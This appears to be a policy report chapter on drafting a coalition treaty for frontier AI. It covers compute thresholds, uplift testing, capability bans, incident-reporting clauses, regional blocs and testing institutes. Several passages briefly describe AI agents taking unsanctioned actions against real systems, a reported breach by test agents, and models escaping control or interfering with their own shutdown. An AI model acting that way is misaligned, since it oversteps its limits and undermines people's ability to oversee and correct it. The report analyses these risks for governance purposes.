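Viet Nam and Kazakhstan show that middle-income countries can pass AI laws. Kazakhstan's president signed one in November 2025, and Viet Nam's National Assembly passed one the next month. Both laws sort AI systems into three levels of risk, mainly by what people use them for and whom they could hurt. This works for medical software, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, and some of the worst dangers exist before anyone puts it to a particular use.

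### Which models the rule covers

Most existing definitions would do little to help decide whether a rule covers a frontier model. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or a type of it, and fifteen of those rely on a written description alone, such as "AI that generates text or images". The other two, the EU and South Korea, also use training compute, which can be measured, but they set different thresholds.

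The EU's heavier duties apply to the model described earlier, which was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, unless its developer can show that it is an exception. South Korea's rule covers a model only if it reaches 10²⁶ operations, is state of the art and poses a sufficiently severe risk. It doesn't cover this model, which is below the compute threshold.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Further conditions | Model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
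|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ | None, but the developer can contest the result | Covered |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ | State of the art, and severe risk | Not covered |
| California | 10²⁶ | None for the definition of a frontier model | Not covered |

The European version suits a coalition better. A company that sells this model in Germany has already prepared safety documents for the EU, so giving copies to Kenya's regulator would take little extra work. If the treaty used the 10²⁶ threshold, the regulator would have no right to see them. The European version also puts the burden of proof on the company, and a small ministry can check a company's argument much more easily than it can prove that a model is among the world's most dangerous.

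A threshold of 10²⁵ operations also has drawbacks. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025, and regulators will have to deal with more every year. Proposals for international treaties often set the threshold lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed several, with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. On the assumptions used earlier, the Nusajaya site in Johor could perform 10²⁵ operations in about eight hours and 10²¹ in three seconds. A rule at 10²¹ would cover so many small models that officials would have little time for the dangerous ones.

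Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, below the Korean threshold, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, below the European one. Some of the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed therefore call for governments to revise the threshold every year, and one pair of researchers suggests doing so every couple of months.

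The drafters could put the threshold in an annex and let members change it by a two-thirds vote, because a new round of ratifications for every change would be unworkable. The Montreal Protocol has a similar procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds every party. The treaty should also let members apply the rule to a particular model below the threshold if tests show it is dangerous, as the EU and South Korea can.

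The scope clause could read: "This treaty applies to any AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including fine-tuning, from the start of training and whether or not anyone outside the company uses it." The last part would cover research prototypes like the one in OpenAI's July test. Half of the 52 definitions in the survey describe a model, but most of the others are vague about whether they mean a model, a product built on it or a service. The clause should therefore state that it regulates the model's developer, so that a Kenyan start-up building a farming app on someone else's model would know that the treaty's duties don't apply to it.

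Fine-tuning is harder to deal with. European guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than any start-up could run. This threshold protects small companies from a provider's obligations, but it would also exempt someone who removed a model's safeguards, because doing so takes very little compute. A ban on dangerous conduct would have to cover the removal of safeguards.

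### Who assesses the risk

Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions on assessing large-scale risks, but few of these provisions would lead to a warning in time. Fewer than a third apply before a model's release. In 46 percent, a public authority does the assessment, always from outside the company and after release. Fewer than a quarter require the assessor to send the results to a named authority, so most findings can stay with the assessor.

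The existing provisions also rarely address catastrophic risk. Only 11 mention loss of control, and 11 mention help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Outside the EU, only South Korea imposes binding duties of this kind on AI companies, and those duties name no catastrophic risk. They refer to matters such as public health, critical infrastructure and financial stability, so a company could write a thorough assessment without discussing whether its model might escape.

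The Kenyan bill would require annual impact assessments of high-risk systems in fields such as healthcare, education and law enforcement, according to HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). A yearly schedule is reasonable for a hospital's software, but if a developer can train a frontier model in days or weeks, it could train one, use it internally and replace it between assessments. A treaty should instead require an assessment before a large training run, before the first internal use, before release and after any major change.

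The developer has to write the assessment because nobody else has the training records. It also has an interest in a reassuring result, so the clause should list the risks to examine and require the developer to send the full assessment to a regulator within a fixed time. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted rules that require assessments from developers, so their lawyers would have to add catastrophic risks but wouldn't need a new legal concept.

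Schwab and colleagues describe two researchers who disagree about whether other countries need to require such assessments if the EU already does. Christoph argues that a company can give full documents to European customers and much thinner ones to customers elsewhere, because it can change the paperwork without changing the model. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that follows them protects everybody.

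Both are probably right, one about safeguards and the other about information. A safeguard that a developer builds into its model for Europe may well protect users in Jakarta too. But Indonesia's regulator wouldn't automatically receive the developer's assessment, and would need its own legal right to it if it had to decide whether to let the model into the country.

### Who tests, and what counts as a pass

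There are far more provisions on testing than on risk assessment, but they carry even less legal force. Of the 136 provisions on testing or checking AI, six are in binding law, and only two of those, the European and Korean articles discussed above, apply to a model's developer. Ninety of the 136 let an organisation check itself, and only 30 allow or require an independent tester.

Even a binding duty would be weak if it copied the usual wording, because in most cases the text names a kind of test, such as "safety testing", without specifying what result would be bad enough to stop a release. Tests of whether people can override or shut down a system appear three times in one document from the Australian state of New South Wales and once in India's voluntary guidelines. Human uplift tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appear only in the EU's code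 of practice and the British AI Security Institute's description of its methods.

An uplift test shows why the wording matters. Suppose testers give 200 volunteers without specialist training a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Ten of the 100 volunteers who have only a search engine succeed, compared with 25 of the 100 who can also use the model. The measured uplift is 15 percentage points, but with groups this size the true figure could plausibly be from about 5 to 25.

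Suppose the treaty allows an uplift of up to 10 points. Whether the model passes on the same evidence then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that the model exceeds the limit, the model passes, because the true figure could be 5. If the developer must prove that the model is within the limit, it fails, because the true figure could be 25.

Researchers disagree about who should bear that burden. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Miotti and Wasil to make developers supply positive evidence that a model is safe. Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger and suggests designing tests clear enough to convince the public. It makes more sense for a coalition to put the burden on developers, who can afford a larger trial. With 1,000 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between roughly 12 and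 18 points, and the model would fail under either rule.

Passing the tests wouldn't prove that a model was safe. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. The UK's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model may answer hard biology questions without being much help to someone in a laboratory. The treaty should therefore treat test results as grounds for stopping a release, but a pass should never protect the developer from later action.

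The clause could require developers to have a body approved by a member government test each covered model against limits listed in an annex, and to wait for the result before releasing the model. Kenya's and Nigeria's bills already contain part of this procedure, since both would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. The difficulty is finding bodies with enough staff and access to do the work.

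### Banning conduct or banning capability

A ban on a use forbids people to do something with AI, such as producing images of child abuse. A ban on a capability forbids a model that can do something, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Governments much prefer to ban uses. Of the 127 prohibitions Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

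Bans on conduct are easier to write because the conduct is often a crime already. Police know how to investigate it, and courts know what evidence to ask for. These bans also leave useful abilities legal, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a bank fix them as well as help a thief exploit them. Middle-income countries' bills mostly follow this approach. Brazil's would ban autonomous weapons, systems meant to produce child abuse material, and the prediction of crime from personality traits, according to Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara*. Kenya's would ban government social scoring and subliminal manipulation.

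Punishment after a catastrophe, though, is of little use. A prosecutor can't undo an engineered pandemic, and if a model acts without instructions, there may be nobody with criminal intent to charge. The strongest argument for capability bans is that a model's capabilities can be tested before release, but drafters will find very little in existing law to copy. The survey found one prohibition on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking by AI. No prohibition specified how capable a model had to be for it to apply.

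Loss of control has more provisions, most of them Emirati, but they differ on what to forbid. The UAE's ethics guidelines rule out AI that hurts or deceives people on its own. The New South Wales framework calls for limits on self-replication and a way to switch a system off immediately. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. If a model copied itself to another server without hurting or deceiving anyone, it would breach the New South Wales limits but perhaps not the Emirati ones.

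Governments seem to give less thought to enforcing absolute bans than to enforcing conditional ones. Of the 39 absolute bans in the survey, 27 have no stated way of detecting a breach. An absolute ban on models that can hack would also cover many that companies already sell, including ones that defend networks, and developers would probably leave the coalition's markets rather than withdraw those models. A conditional ban is more realistic and could read: "No developer may release a covered model whose uplift in making a mass-casualty weapon exceeds the limit in Annex B, unless an approved tester has confirmed that its safeguards keep the uplift below that limit."

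In practice, this wording would prohibit publishing the weights of any model above the limit. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so no tester could honestly confirm that they would hold. The prohibition is probably right where the forbidden capability involves weapons that could cause mass casualties, but it would affect countries that rely on open models because they can't afford the alternatives. The drafters would need to keep the list of forbidden capabilities short and explain to those governments that the models their start-ups use today would remain available if they tested below the limit.

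The treaty also needs to ban a few kinds of conduct. One ban should make it an offence to remove a model's safeguards to help with a mass-casualty attack, which would cover fine-tuning that uses too little compute to reach a compute threshold. Most members could add this offence to an existing criminal or cybercrime law without creating a new regulator.

### Reporting incidents

A regulator can't really enforce a duty to report unless the law specifies who receives the report, what event triggers it, the deadline and the consequence for not reporting. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, but only three include both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report serious problems with their own use of generative AI within 72 hours.

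The survey found no binding duty outside the EU for AI developers to report serious incidents, but Viet Nam's law, which the survey didn't cover, contains one. The EU's rule for the most capable models, Article 55, requires developers to report "without undue delay" but doesn't set a fixed number of days. The EU's code of practice does set deadlines, but only for companies that have signed it.

A treaty could put all four parts into two sentences:

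"A developer must notify the national AI authority within 72 hours of having reason to suspect that a covered model, in use or under test, has entered a computer system without permission, escaped its developer's control, or contributed to a death or the failure of a vital service. A developer that fails to do so may be fined up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual revenue."

| Part | In the sample clause | An existing text where it is weak or missing |
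|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The national AI authority | A British template asks companies to have reporting procedures, but not to report |
| Trigger | Unauthorised access, escape, death or failure of a vital service | Singapore's framework recommends reports above a threshold that it doesn't set |
| Deadline | 72 hours from reason to suspect | Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has no fixed period |
| Consequence | A fine of up to 2 percent of revenue | 19 of the 27 provisions have none |

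The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how this wording could change a reporting deadline. OpenAI found the evidence against its own agents on 20 July, so a deadline counted from certain knowledge would have fallen on 23 July. But Hugging Face had published its account on 16 July. If that account gave OpenAI reason to suspect its own test, the sample clause would have required a report by 19 July, four days earlier. Lawyers would argue about when suspicion began, but a company that ran hacking tests that week would struggle to claim it had no reason to check.

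Reports from victims would help too, although a victim often doesn't know that an AI model is responsible. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, already requires cyber incidents to be reported within six hours, and its guidance lists attacks carried out with AI among the incidents to report. Other members could add a similar line to their cybersecurity rules. An official who received both kinds of report could then compare the times and methods they describe.

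The fine also needs careful wording. Nigeria's bill sets a fine of up to 10 million naira (about $7,000) or up to 2 percent of a provider's annual gross revenue. Two percent of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026 alone is $326 million. A treaty that copied this formula would have to add "whichever is higher", because otherwise a developer's lawyers would argue that the lower limit applies.

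However, heavy fines can discourage honest reporting. India's government wants companies to come forward, so it plans a national database where they can report AI incidents without the threat of a penalty. The treaty could combine the two approaches by fining companies that fail to report, while promising that regulators won't use a prompt and accurate report as the basis for a fine over the incident itself. Victims should keep their right to sue, so that companies can't use the promise to escape liability.

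This protection matters most for near misses, where a model almost causes harm but somebody stops it. The survey found no binding duty to report these. The closest thing is in South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies, under which a company should report when it thinks a serious incident may happen. Few companies will voluntarily report a near miss, because it does them no harm if nobody hears about it. The drafters could require a short report within 30 days of any test in which a model got round the limits its developer had set.

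Each government should send copies of the reports to the coalition's shared office. Every reporting duty in the survey concerns an organisation's own model or service, and nobody is responsible for comparing reports about different models. If regulators in Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia each received one report of a model interfering with its own shutdown, each might treat it as a fault in a single product. An official who saw all three reports could ask whether the developers had used the same training method.

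## Giving the rule legal force through a regional bloc

The clause giving developers 72 hours to report an incident will have no legal force until a lawmaking body adopts it. In the sample plan, each country ratifies the treaty and then passes its own statute. A regional bloc might shorten this process, since some blocs can make one rule that applies in every member state. But no bloc includes all five drafting countries. Brazil is in Mercosur, Kenya is in the East African Community (EAC) and the African Union, Indonesia and Malaysia are in ASEAN, and India belongs to no bloc that could realistically adopt the rule. Blocs are therefore most useful for extending the rule to a drafting country's neighbours.

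### What each bloc can do

The table summarises the blocs' founding treaties and later protocols.

| Bloc | How it decides | Effect in national law | Court or dispute body | Remedy for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Consensus, or two-thirds of members | A convention binds only states that ratify it | No general court in operation | Sanctions, if the heads of state agree on them |
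| ECOWAS (West Africa) | Unanimity, consensus or two-thirds, depending on the subject | Regulations apply directly; directives need national laws | Community Court of Justice, Abuja | Binding judgment; loss of loans or voting rights |
| EAC | Regional assembly passes a bill; every head of state must assent | Acts have the force of law in all members | East African Court of Justice, Arusha | Binding judgment; heads of state decide on further action |
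| Andean Community | Usually an absolute majority in its Commission; consensus among foreign ministers | Decisions apply directly once published | Court of Justice, Quito | Other members may suspend trade benefits |
| Mercosur | Consensus, with all members present | Every member must first incorporate the decision | Arbitrators, then a review tribunal in Asunción | Temporary trade countermeasures |
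| ASEAN | Consensus | Each member passes its own law | No court; panels for economic agreements | Unresolved cases go to the leaders' summit |
| CARICOM (Caribbean) | No votes against and three-quarters in favour | Binds governments; private parties only after national procedures | Caribbean Court of Justice, Port of Spain | Binding judgment, including damages |

The Andean Community, whose members are Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, has the fastest procedure. Under its *Protocol of Cochabamba Amending the Treaty Creating the Court of Justice*, a decision binds the four governments on the day the bloc approves it. It normally applies inside each country once it appears in the bloc's official gazette, with no vote in any parliament. The bloc's Commission adopted Decision 486, a full code on patents and trademarks, on 14 September 2000, and it took effect 11 weeks later, on 1 December.

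Suppose the Commission adopted the reporting clause and Bolivia never named an authority to receive the reports. The bloc's secretariat would write to Bolivia, which would have at most 60 days to answer. If the secretariat found a breach and Bolivia still did nothing, the case would go to the court in Quito. Peru could also complain, and could go to the court itself if the secretariat hadn't ruled within 65 days. If Bolivia lost, it would have 90 days to comply before the court could let the other members suspend some of its trade benefits. Anyone whose rights the breach affected could also bring a case and use the judgment to claim compensation from Bolivia before a national judge.

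Developers could challenge the rule in the same court. A company has two years to ask it to annul a decision that affects the company's interests, and could argue, for example, that the treaties give the bloc no power over AI testing. The rule stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it to prevent damage that would be hard to repair. A larger limitation is that the court penalizes governments, not companies. For companies to be fined, the decision would have to name the national agencies responsible and set the fines, or leave both to national law. The four members also produce less than 1 percent of world GDP, so a developer could afford to leave.

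ECOWAS, which has 12 members, can make directly applicable regulations too. Its directives, which set a goal and leave each member to pass its own law, can take many years to have any effect. A 2011 directive on cybercrime gave members until January 2014 to comply. Nigeria passed its cybercrime act in 2015, and Liberia's dates from 2025, according to allAfrica's *Liberia*. The bloc's court can rule against a government that is late, but governments have ignored many of its judgments. If Nigeria wanted its neighbours to adopt the reporting clause, it should ask for a regulation rather than a directive.

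An EAC act is the closest equivalent to ordinary legislation. The bloc's customs act of 2004 replaced its members' separate customs laws from the start of 2005. Kenya could propose the reporting clause as a bill, and if it passed, it would also apply in Tanzania, Uganda, Rwanda and the other four members. The weakness is that a single president can block a bill by refusing assent twice. Residents of the region can challenge a government in the bloc's court, but only within two months.

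The Caribbean Court of Justice has enforced a regional decision against a government that had never put it into national law. In 2013 the court ordered Barbados to pay about $38,600 to Shanique Myrie, a Jamaican whom border officials had mistreated and turned away. Barbados argued that a 2007 CARICOM decision on free movement had no effect without a national statute, but the court ruled that it was binding anyway. Myrie's claim was against a state, though, and a regulator in Barbados would still need a statute before it could fine a developer.

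Mercosur includes a large market but has a slow procedure, the reverse of the Andean Community. Under the 1994 Protocol of Ouro Preto (MERCOSUR, *Additional Protocol to the Treaty of Asunción on the Institutional Structure*), a decision takes effect only after every member has incorporated it into national law, so Brazil could finish its part in a year and then have to wait for Paraguay. If each of the five active members had an independent 80 percent chance of incorporating a decision within two years, the chance that all five would do so is only 33 percent. If only three had to, it would be 94 percent. The drafters evidently expected delays, because they asked a commission of parliamentarians to speed up the national procedures.

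ASEAN has no court, and its charter sends unresolved cases of non-compliance to a summit that works by consensus, so the government at fault has a say in its own case. Binding rules are still possible. In December 1995 ten South-East Asian states signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region, and it entered into force 15 months later. The best opening for AI rules may be the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a trade agreement intended to be binding. ASEAN announced in October 2025 that negotiators had settled most of it.

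### The Malabo Convention as a measure of delay

The African Union can't legislate for its 55 members. Its assembly adopts conventions, and each state then decides whether to ratify them. The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection (the Malabo Convention) shows how long this can take. Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) traces the project to a ministerial declaration in 2009, a first draft in 2011 and an online petition against the text in 2013. The assembly adopted the convention on 27 June 2014.

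The convention needed 15 ratifications to enter into force. Mauritania supplied the last on 9 May 2023, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023), and the convention took effect 30 days later, almost nine years after its adoption. A status list from the African Union (2024) shows that Senegal, the first country to ratify, took more than two years. Mauritania signed in February 2015 but took another eight years to ratify. Cape Verde ratified in November 2020, but its ratification didn't count until it deposited the document with the African Union in February 2022.

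The number of ratifications required also mattered a great deal. Ghana deposited the fifth in June 2019 and Zambia the tenth in March 2021. If the convention had required only five, it would have entered into force almost four years earlier, though for very few countries.

The convention still covers fewer than a third of the African Union's members. By July 2024, 16 states had ratified it, and none of Africa's five largest economies was among them. Nigeria and South Africa had signed without ratifying, and Kenya hadn't signed. In October 2025 the vice-chair of the continent's human rights commission was still urging governments to join, according to allAfrica's *Gambia*. *The African Union Convention on Cybersecurity* (Orji, 2018) attributes the convention's limited effect to slow ratification and a lack of effective regional coordination. Entry into force doesn't seem to have solved the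 coordination problem, because Mondaq's *Cybercrime Threats To Africa In 2026* still describes the continent's cybercrime legislation as fragmented.

The African Union's procedure isn't always this slow, and other organisations have similar delays. The UN's cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in October 2025, has three of the 40 ratifications it needs, according to *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills* by FIRE, an American free-speech group that opposes the treaty.

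| Agreement | Ratifications needed | Wait between signing or adoption and force |
|---|---|---|
| African nuclear-weapon-free zone (1996) | 28 | 13 years |
| Malabo Convention (2014) | 15 | 9 years |
| African Continental Free Trade Area (2018) | 22 | 14 months |
| South-East Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone (1995) | 7 | 15 months |
| Andean Decision 486 (2000) | None | 11 weeks |

The free trade agreement needed more ratifications than the Malabo Convention and got them about seven times as fast. Heads of state campaigned for it, and their governments expected to gain from it. The African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, which is the most like a rule on catastrophic AI risk, took the longest. It banned something that hardly any of the governments were planning to do, as would a ban on dangerous frontier models. Ministers would need another reason to act quickly, such as access to shared computing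 power for countries that ratify early.

If the coalition adopted its treaty on 31 March 2028 and ratification took as long as Malabo's, the treaty would enter into force in March 2037. The African Union adopted Malabo before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the convention took effect six months after ChatGPT's public release. It limits decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, but has no provisions on the developers of AI models. Diallo argues in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention* that the convention needs continual updating.

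The delay would damage a compute threshold even more. If the compute needed for a given ability again fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations when governments adopted the treaty would take about 5 × 10²⁰ nine years later, which the Nusajaya site could perform in under two seconds. The trend probably won't stay that steady for nine years, but even a much slower decline would make the threshold useless. The annex procedure for revising the threshold wouldn't help, because members can't normally use a treaty's amendment rules before the treaty is in force.

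### What the regional AI texts cover

No regional bloc discussed here has adopted a binding rule on frontier models. Since the African Union endorsed its AI strategy in July 2024, African governments have mostly worked on investment, skills and national plans. A declaration from an April 2025 summit in Kigali proposed a $60 billion AI fund. Ebner and colleagues report that African leaders discussed continental governance based on ethics and human rights in May 2025, and they describe a five-year plan to carry out the African Union's strategy. Okolo and Raji counted 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025.

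The African Union's latest work on data suggests that it now prefers guidance to conventions. In October 2026 member states approved the content of a health data framework meant to help them write their own laws. Pan-African News Wire's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026) reports that consultations began in 2025 and that the African Union is expected to consider the text in 2027. That two-year process would be much quicker than the one for the Malabo Convention, but the framework's effect will still depend on the laws each parliament passes.

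ASEAN published a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. The extension covers false information, deepfakes, privacy, copyright and bias. It doesn't set limits on dangerous capabilities or require anyone to report a loss of control. ASEAN's leaders have agreed to create an AI Safety Network, which might eventually advise on such limits.

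Latin American ministers adopted declarations on AI in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024, mainly on ethics, human rights and regional cooperation. The meetings, known as the Santiago Process, have led to action plans but no treaty. A delegate seeking a regional mandate for work on catastrophic risk would find general language on safety in several of these texts, but nothing that obliges a government to act.

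### Whether different rules can do the same job

If blocs can't all adopt the same law, they might still protect people equally well in different ways. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) make this argument in *Pragmatic pluralism*, using 327 documents on AI published between 2015 and 2024 from the African Union (99), ASEAN (85), the G20 (71) and APEC (72), a forum of 21 Pacific economies. They used a language model for a first round of coding, then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped which forums shared them.

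All four forums emphasised the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy, but they proposed different tools. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours supervised trials, ASEAN wants safeguards when a company deploys a system, the African Union wants to close underlying social gaps, and the G20 wants more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues call this functional equivalence, meaning different institutions and rules can achieve similar outcomes. They conclude that negotiators should compare what rules achieve instead of demanding identical laws.

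AI risk isn't one of the ten shared themes. It comes up 14 times in the G20's documents and 19 times in the African Union's, where digital transformation comes up 66 times. APEC and ASEAN each fall below eight mentions, the study's minimum for linking a theme to a forum. These counts probably overstate the attention to catastrophic risk, since "AI risk" can also refer to bias or job losses.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the conclusion that the four approaches are equivalent. The study draws on policy documents, which show what governments promise, and doesn't measure whether any of the approaches reduced bias. With bias, regulators could at least check the results. A lender's software makes thousands of decisions a month, so regulators in Jakarta and Nairobi could compare refusal rates under their different rules and correct whichever rules worked worse.

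Nobody can tell which of two approaches works better against a rare disaster by comparing outcomes in the regions that adopted them. Suppose a region's chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year without any rule, 1.8 percent with a voluntary guide, and 0.5 percent with a binding test before release. Over ten years, the region with the guide would have an 83 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the region with the test would have a 95 percent chance. Most likely, neither region would have a catastrophe, and both governments could claim that their approach worked, even though the yearly risk was more than three times as high under the guide.

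Rules that look alike can also have opposite results. In the earlier example of an uplift test, the same model passed or failed depending on who bore the burden of proof. A survey of documents would probably record both laws as "testing before release".

Turobov and colleagues answer the objection that regional frameworks lack enforcement by arguing that training and peer pressure are themselves a form of enforcement, because a country without qualified staff can't carry out complex safety checks however strict its law is. They are right about governments, but OpenAI already has qualified staff, and a training programme in Lusaka gives it no reason to delay a release.

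The idea is still useful if the coalition sets a stricter test. Two laws should count as equivalent only if they would stop the same model on the same evidence. Members could differ on which agency acts, which statute it uses and whether the fine is civil or criminal. They would have to agree on the capability limits, the burden of proof, the reporting deadline and the power to block a release. One lenient member matters more here than it does for bias, because a model released in one country can do damage in all the others.

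### Latin America and Africa compared

In Latin America, Ebner and colleagues looked at Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay. The main difference they found from the African Union is that Latin America has no continental framework for AI. Seven in nine of their Latin American respondents considered this a constraint, though one interviewee thought it left countries with useful flexibility. Five in nine rated the chance of meaningful convergence on AI standards within two to three years at only 2 out of 5. They mostly blamed political disagreement and the difficulty of coordinating.

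The respondents also disagreed on who should lead, splitting almost evenly between Mercosur and CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region. Interviewees said that none of the region's smaller alliances has enough members or political weight to copy the EU's AI Act. Ebner and colleagues suggest that Latin America look to the African Union as an example.

That advice makes more sense for agreeing on priorities than for making law. The African Union has a common strategy but can't turn it into a rule without dozens of ratifications. Four Latin American countries belong to the Andean Community, whose decisions apply directly and whose court can penalise a member, even though the wider region has no common strategy. The study leaves this out, probably because Colombia is the only Andean Community member among the four countries it covers. Latin American governments have also agreed on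 a strong rule despite their political divisions, banning nuclear weapons in the region through the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco.

The interviewees' point about scale is harder to answer, because Mercosur has less than 3 percent of world GDP and even a perfect Mercosur rule would put limited pressure on a developer. A regional rule would need to match the coalition's treaty closely enough that a company faces the same requirement in Lima, São Paulo and Delhi.

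### Protocol, decision, model law or mutual recognition

A coalition can use four instruments to spread its rule through the blocs.

| Instrument | How it gains force | Likely wait | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to an existing treaty | Each state ratifies | 1 to 13 years | Lasting duties between states |
| Directly applicable decision | The bloc adopts and publishes it | Weeks to months after agreement | A short, uniform rule in a bloc with a working court |
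| Model law | Each parliament passes its own version | 1 to 3 years in willing countries | Members with different legal systems, or no bloc in common |
| Mutual recognition | Regulators accept each other's reports | Months, once national laws exist | Members that already have similar rules |

A protocol adds new duties to a treaty that already exists. The African Union could attach one to Malabo and reuse its definitions and its arrangements for cooperation between national authorities. But if only Malabo's parties could join, the protocol would exclude Kenya, so the drafters should open it to every African Union member and require no more than five or six ratifications. Protocols can also attract unrelated demands. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments are proposing a protocol before anybody has seen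 how the convention works. China's version would make it a crime to spread false information deliberately with AI. A protocol on mass-casualty weapons could easily lose support if it included a clause like that.

A directly applicable decision suits the duty to report incidents, which can be written in two sentences and works the same way everywhere. It suits capability limits less well, because four Andean governments would have to set technical figures that few of their officials could defend in court. They could refer to the coalition's annex instead. The Andean treaty allows a decision to require each member to incorporate it into national law, but this decision should avoid such wording because it would bring back the delay.

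A model law is a draft statute that each country can adapt. The UN's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has influenced legislation in more than 80 countries, although none of them had to use it. A model law is the best instrument for the five founders, since they share no bloc and need national statutes by the end of 2028 anyway. However, a parliament can delete whatever it dislikes. The coalition could require countries to keep a few clauses, such as the 72-hour deadline, if they want other members to accept their tests.

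Under mutual recognition, Malaysia's regulator would accept a test report from a laboratory that India has approved. South-East Asian governments have done this for electrical equipment since 2002, so it fits ASEAN's existing practice better than a common law would. Recognition should cover specific reports, not entire legal systems. The EU judges whether other countries' data-protection laws are adequate as a whole, and Turobov and colleagues count just 16 such decisions.

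Recognition also lets developers choose the most lenient laboratory. Suppose four approved laboratories each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time and a fifth misses it 40 percent of the time. A developer that wanted to pass would go to the fifth. If the coalition required a second report from a laboratory in another country, the chance that both missed the danger would fall to 4 percent if their mistakes were independent. They might not be, because laboratories that use the same published tests tend to overlook the same things.

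The sample group would probably move fastest by writing the model law first and letting each founder take it to its own region. Kenya could propose it as an EAC bill once the Kenyan parliament had passed it. Indonesia and Malaysia could offer to recognise test reports from Viet Nam, which already has an AI law. Brazil shouldn't wait for Mercosur, but it could ask Colombia and Peru to propose the reporting clause to the Andean Commission, where three of the four votes would normally be enough.

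## Building shared capacity to test models and investigate incidents

If the Andean Community adopted the reporting clause, an official in Lima might receive a report that an AI model had broken into a Peruvian bank. The official would need people who could study the model's logs, reproduce its actions and judge whether the developer's explanation was true. Few middle-income governments employ such people. Woo and Yeoh's *The Balancing Act* describes technical AI safety skills as limited in South-East Asia, even though companies there are adopting AI faster than the global average.

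### What testers and investigators have to do

Testers need a version of the model without safety training, which an ordinary paid account doesn't provide. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent will usually refuse to, so a refusal is poor evidence of what it can do. Testers also need the ordinary version, to see how easily its safeguards break. To measure hacking ability, they put the model in an isolated network with known weaknesses, give it tools and a target, and record how far it gets. They repeat the test many times because the same model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

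These tests can cause harm. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. A new institute whose test systems are less isolated from the outside world could easily cause the kind of incident it was set up to prevent, so it should build secure test networks before it asks for dangerous models.

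Checking a sample of a developer's tests takes less work than repeating them all. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded at 10 percent of 200 hacking tasks, and the institute reruns 40 of them, chosen at random. If the figure is right, the institute should see about four successes. Ten or more would happen by chance only about once in 200 checks. A result like that would justify asking for the full records, though it wouldn't prove dishonesty, since the developer may have given the model worse tools than the institute did.

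An investigation needs evidence from both the victim and the developer. After the Hugging Face breach, each company had only its own records. An investigator with access to both sets could have matched the times and accounts. Companies routinely delete logs and replace models, so the investigator would also need the power to order them to preserve those logs and models.

### The bodies that exist

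The UK's institute is the best point of comparison. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff, and by the end of that year it had tested over 30 advanced models. It also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which a new institute could use immediately. But the UK's institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

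India's AI Safety Institute has a looser structure. It connects universities, start-ups, companies and government bodies through a hub-and-spoke model, and is developing tools and frameworks, according to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the IndiaAI Mission, which includes the institute, has ₹1,000 crore (about $110 million) for 2026–27. Most of that money goes to other things, such as computing power. When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it set aside only about ₹20 crore over five years for safe and trusted AI, or 0.2 percent of the total.

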